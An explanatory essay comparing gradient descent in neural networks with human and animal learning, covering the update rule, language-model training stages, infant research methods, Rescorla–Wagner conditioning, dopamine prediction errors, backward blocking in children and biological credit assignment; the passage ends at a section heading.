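# Gradient descent compared with human learning: where the analogy holds, where it breaks, and why it is made

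## Gradient descent and children's learning: the basic terms

Gradient descent is the method engineers use to train nearly all modern neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training starts with poor values for those numbers and changes them in small steps, each meant to make the network's output a little less wrong. Children also get most things wrong at first and improve with experience, so people who write about either subject often borrow terms from the other, saying that networks "learn like children" or that children "train on data".

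How far the comparison holds depends on what "learning" means. A language model goes through several kinds of training, and it can also pick up a task without being trained on it. A one-year-old cannot take a test, so what psychologists know about infants comes from indirect measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

### The update rule

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*, or parameters, and whatever the network learns in training is stored there. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the output is on given examples. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

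w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

L stands for the loss, and ∂L/∂w for its slope with respect to the weight w. The Greek letter η (eta) is the *learning rate*, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The slope points uphill, so the minus sign makes the step go downhill.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w. It receives an input x and predicts wx. Suppose x is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the prediction is 2. If the loss is ½(wx − 6)², its slope with respect to w is (wx − 6)·x, or (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. A negative slope means that raising w would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The next two steps raise it to 2.28 and then to about 2.57, closer to the correct value of 3.

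| Step | w | Prediction | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.88 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.04 | −2.88 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.37 | −1.73 |

The weight approaches 3, where the prediction is exactly right, and each step closes 40% of the remaining gap. The steps get shorter even though the learning rate stays the same, because the slope flattens near the bottom. The learning rate still matters a lot. At 0.5, the weight in this example would jump from 1 to 5, back to 1, and so on forever. At anything above 0.5, every step would land further from 3 than the one before.

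Large networks have billions of weights and a vast number of training examples. Calculating the slopes over every example before each step would be very slow, so engineers estimate them from a small random *batch* of examples, take a step, and draw another batch. This is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), and most large models use some refinement of it. One full pass through the training examples is an *epoch*. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on transcripts of talk around infants for up to 20 epochs, so it was trained on the same conversations up to 20 times.

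With a single weight, finding the slope takes one line of school calculus. In a layered network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a weight near the start affects the error only through the layers after it. *Backpropagation* is the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, computes h = ux and then predicts vh. If x is 2, u is 1 and v is 0.5, then h is 2 and the prediction is 1. The target is 6, so the error is −5. The slope for v is the error times v's input, −5 × 2 = −10. The slope for u is the error times v times x, −5 × 0.5 × 2 = −5. It includes v because u affects the prediction only through v. Repeating this multiplication layer by layer, from output to input, gives the slopes for all the weights of a large network in one backward pass. Gradient descent then uses the slopes to adjust the weights.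 Researchers disagree about whether brains do anything similar.

### How engineers train a language model

Current language models are trained in stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a model starts with random weights, goes through *pretraining* on a very large body of text, and then goes through several later stages called post-training. In pretraining, the model reads text as tokens (units somewhat shorter, on average, than an English word) and predicts each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as maximizing the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The negative of this sum is a loss. The loss for a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it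 gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next.

After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Fine-tuning* is further training on narrower data. Its most common form uses the same prediction loss on a smaller, curated set of instructions, each paired with a good response.

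The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces its own answers, which are scored, and its weights are changed to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come indirectly from people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that human judges compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains against that network's scores. The scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the model Mellum 2 preferred automatic checks because a reward model's noise might have overwhelmed the training signal. In both cases, gradients determine how the weights change. The feedback differs from that in pretraining, where every token has a right answer, because a score may cover a whole attempt at a problem without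 showing which part of it was good.

Reward can also only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a case in which the same recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, an open model family, but did nothing for another, Llama. It attributes the difference to habits such as self-checking that Qwen had already acquired during *mid-training*. This extra stage comes between pretraining and post-training and typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of curated mathematics, science and code. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, but developers do now include such a stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes a sequence of pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and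 reinforcement learning.

In *in-context learning*, a model learns from examples in its input without any change to its weights. If the input contains a few invented words with their English meanings and asks for a translation, the model will often get it right. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the first report of this ability to GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. The model loses what it learned from the examples once they are removed from the input.

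In-context learning is mathematically closer to training than it sounds. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that running one block of a network with examples in its input gives the same result as running it without them after a small change to some of the block's weights. The stored weights do not actually change. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared models given the same information either in their input or through fine-tuning, and found that overall they generalised more flexibly from the input. So when a model is compared to a child, it matters which kind of learning is meant. Pretraining a large model can take months and then stops, whereas in-context learning takes seconds and leaves no lasting change in the model.

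### How psychologists find out what infants know

Babies cannot follow instructions or report their thoughts, so researchers watch what they do. In a typical experiment, the infant sits on a caregiver's lap in a quiet room while a researcher plays sounds or shows pictures, and the data are small acts such as a look, a reach or a turn of the head (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*).

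*Looking time* is the classic measure. Experimenters show an event repeatedly until the infant is used to it, then show two variants, one ordinary and one that should not happen, such as a ball that rolls off a platform and hangs in the air. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, the researchers infer that they expected it to fall. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months and found that they looked about two seconds longer at the unexpected event. The effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations, and one of the paper's two tests for publication bias suggested that published studies overstate it.

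The main problem is that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or simple preference. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when an experimenter secretly swapped one object for another and when the object was merely new. Only the infants' glances towards other people differed between the two cases. Kunin and colleagues have a partial answer. In their data, age predicted how strongly infants reacted to unexpected events but not to visual novelty, while habituation predicted reactions to visual novelty but not to unexpected events. That would be odd if the two reactions were the same. Still, the conclusion can depend on the measure. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* measured pupil size and found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10, an age at which some looking-time studies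 had found them.

*Eye tracking* records where a person looks from moment to moment. To test words, experimenters show a child two pictures, name one, and time how quickly the child looks at it. Frank, Zettersten and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined many such studies and found that recognition becomes faster, more accurate and more consistent from infancy to age five, as vocabulary grows. The method is stronger for averages over many children than for a single baby's score. In *Gazing Into Language Development*, infants' results at 10 months had no significant correlation with their results six weeks later, and on one of the two tasks a correlation of only 0.31 with their results at 18 months. Some studies also have to exclude many children. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on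 spontaneous false belief sensitivity* describes a well-known experiment on whether children foresee what a mistaken person will do, which dropped 11 of 35 participants because they did not look ahead to the action in the warm-up.

A far cheaper way to measure children's vocabulary is to ask their parents. The MacArthur–Bates Communicative Development Inventories, or *CDI*, are checklists of several hundred words on which parents mark what their child understands or says. Marchman and Dale (2023) explain in *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories* that parents see the child for hours in all sorts of settings, and that recognising a word on a list is easier than recalling it. There is one form for 8 to 18 months and another for 16 to 30. Wordbank, an open database, holds more than 80,000 completed forms in 38 languages. Researchers use it to work out a word's age of acquisition,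 the age at which half of children know it by their parents' account.

The CDI's weak point, though, is that parents can't easily see which words a child understands. *Gesture screening in young infants* reports that parents of the very youngest infants credited them with understanding more words than any earlier research would suggest. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, argues that averaging over many parents gives a clear picture. Averaging cancels errors that scatter in both directions, but it does not help if most parents of eight-month-olds overestimate. Parents have to guess less about the words a child says out loud.

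Researchers record a child's surroundings to find out what the child has had to learn from. *Head-mounted cameras* capture something close to the child's own view. Long and colleagues attached cameras to safety helmets and recorded 868 hours of video from 31 families. The collection had grown to 1,428 hours by its second release, towards a goal of 4,000, according to the BabyView project's *Dataset* page. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image-and-text model to compare speech in such videos with what was in view. They found a close match, as when someone says "ball" with a ball in sight, for only about 13% of utterances.

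But a head camera records everything in front of the child, who may be looking at only a corner of it. Infants mostly turn their head and eyes together, and *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites work in which 80% of gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. That region can easily hold several toys. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how Chen Yu's laboratory in Texas avoids this problem with a headset that has two cameras pointing at the eyes and one pointing out. However, families have to come to a flat on campus with nearly 30 cameras in its walls and ceiling. Volunteers are not typical either. In 24 of the 31 BabyView families, at least one parent had a graduate degree.

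*Day-long recordings* capture only sound, using a small device that the child wears. Software, most often a commercial system called LENA, then labels the speech as coming from the child, other children, women or men. It makes enough errors to produce false findings. If it mistakes some of a mother's speech for the child's, talkative mothers will appear to have talkative children even if the two are unrelated. Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025), in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, checked 6,638 short clips by hand and found no correlation between how much the child and other children spoke. For the same clips, LENA's labels gave a weak correlation of 0.07, and an open-source system's labels gave 0.39.

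### Levels of comparison

A child and a model that know the same words may have learned them in different ways. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed in 1982 that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it; the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses; and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. With slight adaptation, the scheme can also be used to compare two learners. They may share a problem and an outcome, a step-by-step procedure, or a physical mechanism, and a match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next.

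A pupil can solve the one-weight network's problem, 2w = 6, by dividing 6 by 2 and writing down 3. The pupil reaches nearly the same answer as the network, but without taking small steps or computing a slope. Another pupil who fills in the table above by hand (1, 1.8, 2.28) follows the network's procedure, using a brain and a pencil instead of a chip.

Even the top level is less certain for children than for models. Engineers write a model's loss themselves, so they know what problem they set, but researchers have to hypothesize what problem a child is solving. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one such disagreement, over the purpose of language. The linguist Noam Chomsky took it to be structuring thought, while others hold that it is communication.

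Similar mistakes don't prove a similar procedure, although psychologists do use error patterns to work out how people think. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability theory in much the way people's do. For example, the chances it gave for an event and for its opposite did not add up to one. The resemblance is quite detailed, but it is only a resemblance in outcome. GPT-4 had trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it could have reproduced people's errors without going through the steps that led people to make them.

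Gradient descent is a procedure, so saying that a child learns by gradient descent is a claim about how the child learns. It is a stronger claim than saying that children and networks both improve with practice or end up with similar vocabularies. Supporting it would take evidence of what changes in the child's brain after a mistake, and in which direction, which word checklists and measurements of looking time cannot provide.

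## Learning from error, and whether the brain follows a gradient

The closest match between gradient descent and animal learning is a formula that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a light or a tone comes before food or a shock. The formula is gradient descent on squared error, and it explains some surprising results in animals. It wrongly predicts the result of a simple experiment with four-year-olds, though gradient descent can predict that result correctly if the learner goes back over earlier events. The formula also covers only a network with a single layer. Brains have many layers of neurons between the senses and the muscles, and neuroscientists still disagree about how a brain could work out which of the connections in between to change.

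### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The rule gives the change in one signal's strength after a single trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between that signal and the outcome. λ (lambda) is what happened, say 1 if food arrived and 0 if it didn't. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, which is the animal's total expectation. The bracket is the gap between the outcome and that expectation. α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that control the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β depends on the outcome.

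To derive this from gradient descent, treat the signals as inputs to a one-layer network. Let xᵢ be 1 if signal i is present and 0 if it is absent. The prediction is then ΣVᵢxᵢ, and the squared-error loss is L = ½(λ − ΣVᵢxᵢ)². Its slope with respect to one strength is

∂L/∂Vᵢ = −(λ − ΣVᵢxᵢ)·xᵢ

A step downhill therefore adds η(λ − ΣVᵢxᵢ)xᵢ to Vᵢ. This is the Rescorla–Wagner formula, with αβ as the learning rate, when the signal is present, and zero when it is absent. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published the same rule for machines in 1960. It was later called the delta rule, and *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater* (Benton, Kamper and colleagues, 2024) describes it as formally equivalent to Rescorla and Wagner's. Their rule differs slightly in that α can vary between signals, in which case the steps still go downhill but not by the steepest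 route.

The rule's best-known success is *blocking*. Suppose a light has come before food so often that its strength is 1. The experimenter then plays a tone with the light before every feeding. The food arrives just as the animal expects, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 and the tone's strength stays at zero. For an animal with no earlier training, the bracket starts at 1, and the two signals share the gain until each reaches about 0.5. Both animals have heard the tone before food equally often, but the rule predicts that only the second will respond to it. Leon Kamin found this effect in rats in the late 1960s, using a noise, a light and a shock. A rule that only counted how often the tone and food occurred together could not explain it.

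A stranger prediction is that signals can lose strength even when food follows them every time. If the light and the tone are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, and are then presented together with the usual amount of food, the total expectation is 2 and the error is −1, so both signals should weaken. Rats show this effect too.

These results concern how expectations change from trial to trial, so they support a claim about the learning procedure as well as its outcome. But they are observations of behaviour, and other procedures can produce some of them. For example, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals stop paying attention to signals that provide no new information, which would also explain blocking.

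### Dopamine and prediction errors

Better evidence that brains compute something like a prediction error comes from neurons that release dopamine. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys learning that a signal came before a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead. If the juice failed to come, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matches a prediction error, which is positive when a reward is unexpected, zero when it is expected and negative when an expected reward doesn't come.

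The formula they used works from moment to moment instead of trial by trial:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this moment, V is the reward the animal expects from here on, and γ (gamma) is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The rule explains why the burst moves to the signal, which is when the expectation suddenly rises. But it is not quite gradient descent, because the target, r + γV(next), contains the learner's own estimate and the rule treats that estimate as fixed, so the updates are not in general the gradient of any loss.

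The dopamine signal also seems to cause learning. Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues reported in 2013 that they repeated the blocking experiment with rats and used light to activate dopamine neurons just as the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, although blocking would normally have prevented this.

Prediction error is still the leading account of what dopamine neurons signal, but there are competing accounts. These neurons also respond to novelty, threats and movement. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a process in which the animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it. Other laboratories replied that a properly specified prediction-error model fits such data as well. All of these recordings come from monkeys and rodents, so applying the findings to children requires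 an extra assumption. Roughly the same signal also reaches a great many synapses (the connections between neurons), so it can convey that things went better than expected but not which synapse was responsible.

### Backward blocking in children

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the weight of an absent signal cannot change, because its x is 0 and so its slope is 0. The rule can still handle ordinary blocking, where the light is trained alone before it is paired with another signal. It has trouble with *backward blocking*, where the learner sees two possible causes together, then one of them alone, and has to revise a belief about the absent one.

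Sobel (2011), in *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children’s Reasoning about Possibility*, describes a test of this that he published with Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik in 2004. Children watched a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets", touched it. All the blocks looked alike. Two new blocks, A and B, set off the machine together, and then A set it off alone. A is clearly a blicket, but B may or may not be, since A would have set off the machine without it. Beforehand, the experimenters had shown some children twelve blocks, two of them blickets, and other children twelve blocks, ten of them blickets.

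The children also judged a different pair that had only set off the machine together. Their answers about that pair show what they would have thought of B if they hadn't seen A alone. In *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities*, McClelland and Thompson (2007) compare the four-year-olds' answers with an ideal calculation and with the output of a neural network they built.

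| How likely is B to be a blicket? | Rare: A and B together only | Rare: then A alone | Common: A and B together only | Common: then A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds saying yes | 78% | 25% | 97% | 81% |
| Ideal calculation | 55% | 23% | 86% | 85% |
| McClelland and Thompson's network | 67% | 22% | 86% | 84% |

When blickets were rare, seeing A work alone cut the share of participants who called B a blicket from 78% to 25%. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict this drop. Under the rule, training on A and B together moves the associative strength of each towards 0.5, and seeing A work alone then raises A's strength but leaves B's unchanged. If A instead fails alone, B must be a blicket, and three- and four-year-olds gave that answer 99% of the time, but the rule again leaves B's strength unchanged.

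The ideal calculation uses Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Let p be the share of blocks that are blickets. After A and B have set off the machine together, either A alone is a blicket, or B alone, or both, with chances in proportion to p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and p². That makes B's probability 1/(2 − p), or 55% when p is one in six. Once A has worked alone, the best estimate for B is the base rate, which becomes 3 in 13, or 23%, when A is counted as one more blicket. Sobel uses Bayesian inference to describe which answer is reasonable, which is Marr's computational level. He leaves open how children reach that answer and does not suggest that they do these sums.

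Defenders of error-driven learning therefore looked for a procedure that reaches the same answer. One idea is that children go back over the earlier event. Musca and Vallabha (2005), in *A non-Bayesian Account of the “Causal Reasoning” in Sobel, Tenenbaum & Gopnik*, show how this works with the delta rule. Suppose A and B start at 0.5 each and the learning rate is 0.2. Seeing A alone produces an error of 0.5, so A rises to 0.6. Replaying the earlier event now gives a total of 1.1, which is too high by 0.1, so A falls to 0.58 and B to 0.48. After another round, A is at about 0.64 and B at 0.45. With more rounds, A approaches 1 and B approaches 0. The same kind of overshoot weakens rats' responses to two good signals when they are presented together.

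So gradient descent can lower B when it runs over both events, but not when it runs on one event at a time. Engineers routinely pass over the same examples several times, so this difference matters for the analogy. Musca and Vallabha built a larger model in which one network generated imitations of its past training for another, and they made the simulated three-and-a-half-year-olds replay less than the simulated four-and-a-half-year-olds. The model reproduced most of the age differences, but not the younger children's habit of calling B a blicket even when blickets were rare. Musca and Vallabha attributed that habit to a bias towards saying yes.

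McClelland and Thompson's network also needed replay. It had slow-changing weights that stood for background knowledge, and a fast system that gave each new block its own representation. Backpropagation adjusted these representations over repeated passes through the events. With these passes, the network came close to the right answers in the table, but when it received each event only once, in the order children saw them, it failed just as the simpler rule does. McClelland and Thompson worry that rapid mental replay would take time and effort. Children saw each event once or twice, whereas Musca and Vallabha's networks trained on the events for up to 10,000 passes.

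In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed a different repair, which gives an absent signal a negative learning rate if the learner has reason to expect it. When A does better than predicted, B loses strength at once, with no replay. But the rule changes a weight that had no part in the prediction, so it is no longer gradient descent on the prediction error. As Benton and colleagues note, it also fails to predict that children will answer differently depending on whether blickets are rare or common.

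Age complicates all of these accounts. Three-year-olds called B a blicket about as often when blickets were rare (81%) as when they were common (88%), which looks like simple association. But frequency did affect their answers when the story was about what someone liked. Sobel describes a version in which the same machine had cardboard eyes and was called "Mr. Blicket", and its activation meant that he liked a block. When he liked most blocks, 93% of three-year-olds said he liked B, compared with 44% when he liked few. When the experimenter said instead that he was "thinking about" a block, 72% chose B even though such blocks were rare. The events were the same in each version, so weaker memory cannot fully explain the younger children's answers. Sobel's explanation is that three-year-olds understand desires as lasting and having causes, but do not yet think that way about machines or thoughts.

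The evidence on four-year-olds is also somewhat uncertain. In 2009, McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which an unrelated third object set off the machine instead of A. Five- and six-year-olds showed ordinary and backward blocking equally strongly, and four-year-olds showed neither. Neither result fits the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which predicts that ordinary blocking should be easy and backward blocking impossible.

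Benton and colleagues made the task harder for 5- and 6-year-olds by using three objects. When all three set off the machine together and then one did so alone, the children became less confident about the other two. When two of the three set it off in the second step, the children showed no sign of revising their judgements. Across the two experiments, a simple delta-rule network fitted the answers better than a Bayesian model in seven of ten comparisons, although the overall margins were small. Benton and colleagues suggest that children fall back on association as the possibilities multiply, since two objects allow four combinations of blickets and non-blickets but four objects allow sixteen. They had not told the children how common blickets were, which is the kind of information a Bayesian model uses best. A follow-up study, *Encouraging Bayesian inference in a task that assesses 5-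 and 6-year-olds’ Backwards Blocking*, gave children this information and found that it affected their judgements.

### Credit assignment in layered networks

With one layer, the slope for a synapse depends only on the error and whether the synapse's own input was active. With more layers, it also depends on synapses further along. In the earlier two-weight example, with input x = 2 and weights u = 1 and v = 0.5, the slope for u was the error × v × x, or −5 × 0.5 × 2 = −5. The synapse that stores u would therefore need information about the strength of a later synapse, v. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and backpropagation solves it in a way that looks hard for a brain to carry out.

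Synapses carry signals in one direction, so the error would have to return along a separate path. For the calculation to be correct, that path's strength would have to equal v and change whenever v changed. Backpropagation also runs in two phases. The computer calculates the output and stores every neuron's activity, then sends errors backwards without altering the stored values. The cortex works continuously, and signals from higher areas change how its neurons fire. Finally, errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. A neuron could signal errors by firing above or below a resting rate, but one that rarely fires has little room to go lower.

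*Feedback alignment*, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes the need for matching weights. It sends the error back through fixed random connections, and the network still learns. In the two-weight example, this means using a fixed feedback weight b in place of v when calculating the change to u. If b is 0.3, the slope for u is −3 instead of −5, which is the wrong size but has the right sign. If b is −0.3, the slope has the wrong sign, so u starts to fall when it should rise. With small steps, u keeps falling until it is well below zero, and the negative u then pushes v below zero too. Once v has the same sign as b, the feedback changes u in the right direction. Over the whole process, the prediction drops to about −1.9 before climbing to the correct 6, with u at about −1.57 and v at about −1.92.

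Larger networks partly align in the same way. However, Lillicrap and other colleagues later found that the method did poorly on large image-recognition tasks, while a version that trained the feedback weights to match the forward ones performed nearly as well as backpropagation.

*Predictive coding* is a different proposal that starts from perception. Kataoka and Doya (2026), in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, describe two kinds of neuron. Representation neurons hold the current estimate of the outside world and send predictions to the layer below. Error neurons compare each prediction with the actual activity in that layer and send the difference back up. The estimate then shifts to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats until the estimate settles. For example, suppose the value expected from past experience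 is 10 and the sensed value is 14. If both are equally reliable, the estimate settles at 12. If the sensed value has four times the variance of the expected one, the estimate settles at 10.8. The synapses change only after the estimate has settled. Each change depends on the activity of the neurons that the synapse connects, so it doesn't require information about the strength of distant synapses.

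Predictive coding in this formulation is still gradient descent, but it lowers *free energy*, an upper limit on how surprising the sensory input is. Both the estimate and the weights move down the slope of free energy. Kataoka and Doya point out that standard versions treat a neuron's output as proportional to its input, which allows impossible negative firing rates. They derive a version that permits realistic response curves. Their derivation shows that such a circuit is mathematically possible, but it doesn't establish that cortex contains one.

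In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued that networks of this kind learn by *prospective configuration*, their term for a process that works in a different order from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the network is given the correct outcome and its activity first shifts towards the pattern that would have produced it. The weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

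In one example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. An injured ear then keeps it from hearing the water, though it can still smell the fish. Backpropagation responds to the missing sound by weakening the connections from sight that both expectations share, so the bear also expects less smell, even though that expectation was correct. In prospective configuration, the shared neurons become less active before any weight changes. Because this would lower the smell prediction too, the network strengthens the smell connection to compensate. In simulations, prospective configuration reduced interference between old and new learning and reproduced several patterns from human and animal experiments. These results make it a plausible procedure, but they do not show that neurons carry it out.

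### Teaching signals in real neurons

Much of the recent physiology concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives input. The main neurons of the cortex have *basal* dendrites near the cell body and *apical* dendrites that extend to a distant tuft, where much of the input comes from other cortical areas. In several theories, the basal dendrites handle the incoming information while the apical ones receive something like a teaching signal. A neuron could then do both at once rather than in separate phases.

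Learning affects the branches differently. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, trained mice to fear a sound and recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. Afterwards the tuft dendrites responded more strongly to sound, but the basal dendrites did not. The neurons also fired more. These results fit the idea of separate compartments but do not show that the tuft receives an error signal.

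In April 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported that synapses within a single neuron follow different learning rules. They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning to press a lever. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on basal dendrites strengthened when they were active together with the neuron's own output. According to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, researchers had usually assumed that one set of rules applied throughout. Backpropagation applies the same formula to every weight, so the finding is evidence against the brain using a literal copy of it. It doesn't rule out gradient descent, because dendrites with different functions might need different local rules to lower the same loss.

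The strongest support for backpropagation-like learning comes from an experiment by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT. They used the activity of a few neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, to control a striped pattern on a screen. When one group of four or five neurons became more active and a second group became less active, the pattern turned towards a target position that earned the mouse a reward. Because the researchers had set this rule themselves, they knew how each neuron's activity needed to change, which is rarely possible in a natural task. Signals in the neurons' distant dendrites, measured relative to those in the cell body, carried information about errors and rewards, and their sign depended on which group a neuron belonged to. These signals also predicted how the neuron's activity would change as the mouse learned.

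A single dopamine-like number could not produce opposite signals in neighbouring neurons, so the experiment is good evidence that individual neurons receive their own learning signals. It does not show that the brain calculated those signals by passing errors back through several layers, or that their size matched a gradient.

The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has long been another candidate for learning from error. *Climbing fibres* reach its main output neurons and appear to carry error signals. The 2019 review *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that these signals are graded rather than all-or-nothing. In the usual account, a synapse weakens if it was active when an error signal arrived. The review also discusses a rule from Guy Bouvier and colleagues, in which the synapse weakens only if a spontaneous climbing-fibre signal disturbs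 the movement and a second signal then indicates an error, but it says existing eye-movement data do not support this rule.

Even so, the proposal illustrates how a learner can follow a gradient without a backward pass, by changing something slightly and seeing whether the result improves. In the one-weight network from the previous section, raising w from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 8 to about 7.92, which implies a slope of about −8, the same as calculus gives. The method is slow because, although one test is enough to estimate the slope for a single weight, the learner needs many trials to separate the effects of many weights varying at once.

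### Learning that follows no gradient

All these proposals assume that synapses would change in the direction that reduces error if they had access to the gradient. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) question that assumption in *Curl Descent*. They note that direct evidence of gradient-based learning in real neural circuits is still lacking, and that the same local activity can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. If these differences do not depend on how each synapse contributes to the error, some synapses will change in the direction that increases it. Ninou and colleagues asked whether a network could still learn under these conditions.

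The simplest case of *curl descent* has two weights in a chain, w₁ and w₂, whose product should equal a target s. Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − w₁w₂). Curl descent reverses the sign of the second rate, which makes the weights move along a circle around zero. A rule that can send the weights all the way round a circle cannot be gradient descent on any loss, because gradient descent lowers the loss as it moves and so never returns to where it started.

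It can still find the answer, depending on where the weights start. When s is 1, weights that start at 0.1 and 2 move to about 0.52 and 1.93, whose product is 1, and stay there, but weights that start at 0.1 and 0.2 cycle forever and their product never exceeds 0.025. In larger networks with one hidden layer, the result depended on which synapses had the reversed rule. Reversing the rule at some of the synapses into the output neuron often did little harm, and the theoretical limit for stable solutions was about half of them. Reversing it in the earlier layer could make learning chaotic unless the hidden layer was more than about three times as wide as the input.

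Reversing the learning rule at a few synapses even helped. In a network with 1,010 weights, reversing it for a single weight made learning faster, because the loss could rise for a while, which let the weights move away from places where gradient descent slows down. These were small simulated networks with one output, learning to imitate other small networks. Ninou and colleagues acknowledge that varied rules in the brain might be compatible with gradient descent, if each cell's rule makes up for differences in how that cell works or connects. But they showed that learning can succeed without following a gradient, so a child's successful learning is not evidence that the brain follows one.

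Gradient descent can also be defined so broadly that almost any steady improvement counts. The steepest way down depends on how one measures distance between sets of weights, and *natural gradient* methods use measures other than the usual one. Ninou and colleagues discuss a 2024 proof by Shoji and colleagues that any rule that steadily lowers a cost over some period is a natural gradient for some such measure. Curl descent falls outside the proof only because its loss does not always fall. By this definition, a child who gets steadily better at catching a ball is following a gradient whatever happens in the child's brain, so calling the process gradient descent adds nothing beyond the fact that the child improves.

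The more informative claim is that the brain estimates how each synapse affects the error and changes the synapse accordingly. Improvement alone does not prove this, since evolution produced better eyes without any animal calculating a slope, and a person can find a better route to work by trying a few and keeping the fastest. The claim is quite plausible for a single layer because the estimate is simple. The brain would only need to compare the outcome with the expectation and adjust whichever synapses were active at the time. Dopamine neurons may well supply the comparison. For deeper layers, the best test is to reverse a neuron's effect on the outcome and see whether its teaching signal also reverses. The MIT experiment came close by comparing neurons with opposite effects, but only in mice and only for neurons connected directly to the result.

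## Why some things are learned before others

Infants can tell animals from vehicles before they can tell dogs from rabbits, and many children who have been saying "went" start to say "goed" as well. Neural networks show similar patterns during training. Researchers have often taken these similarities as evidence that children learn the way networks do, and the argument is attractive because it doesn't require recordings from neurons. But a mathematical account of one simple kind of network shows that the order of learning depends on the data as much as on the learner.

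### Strong patterns first

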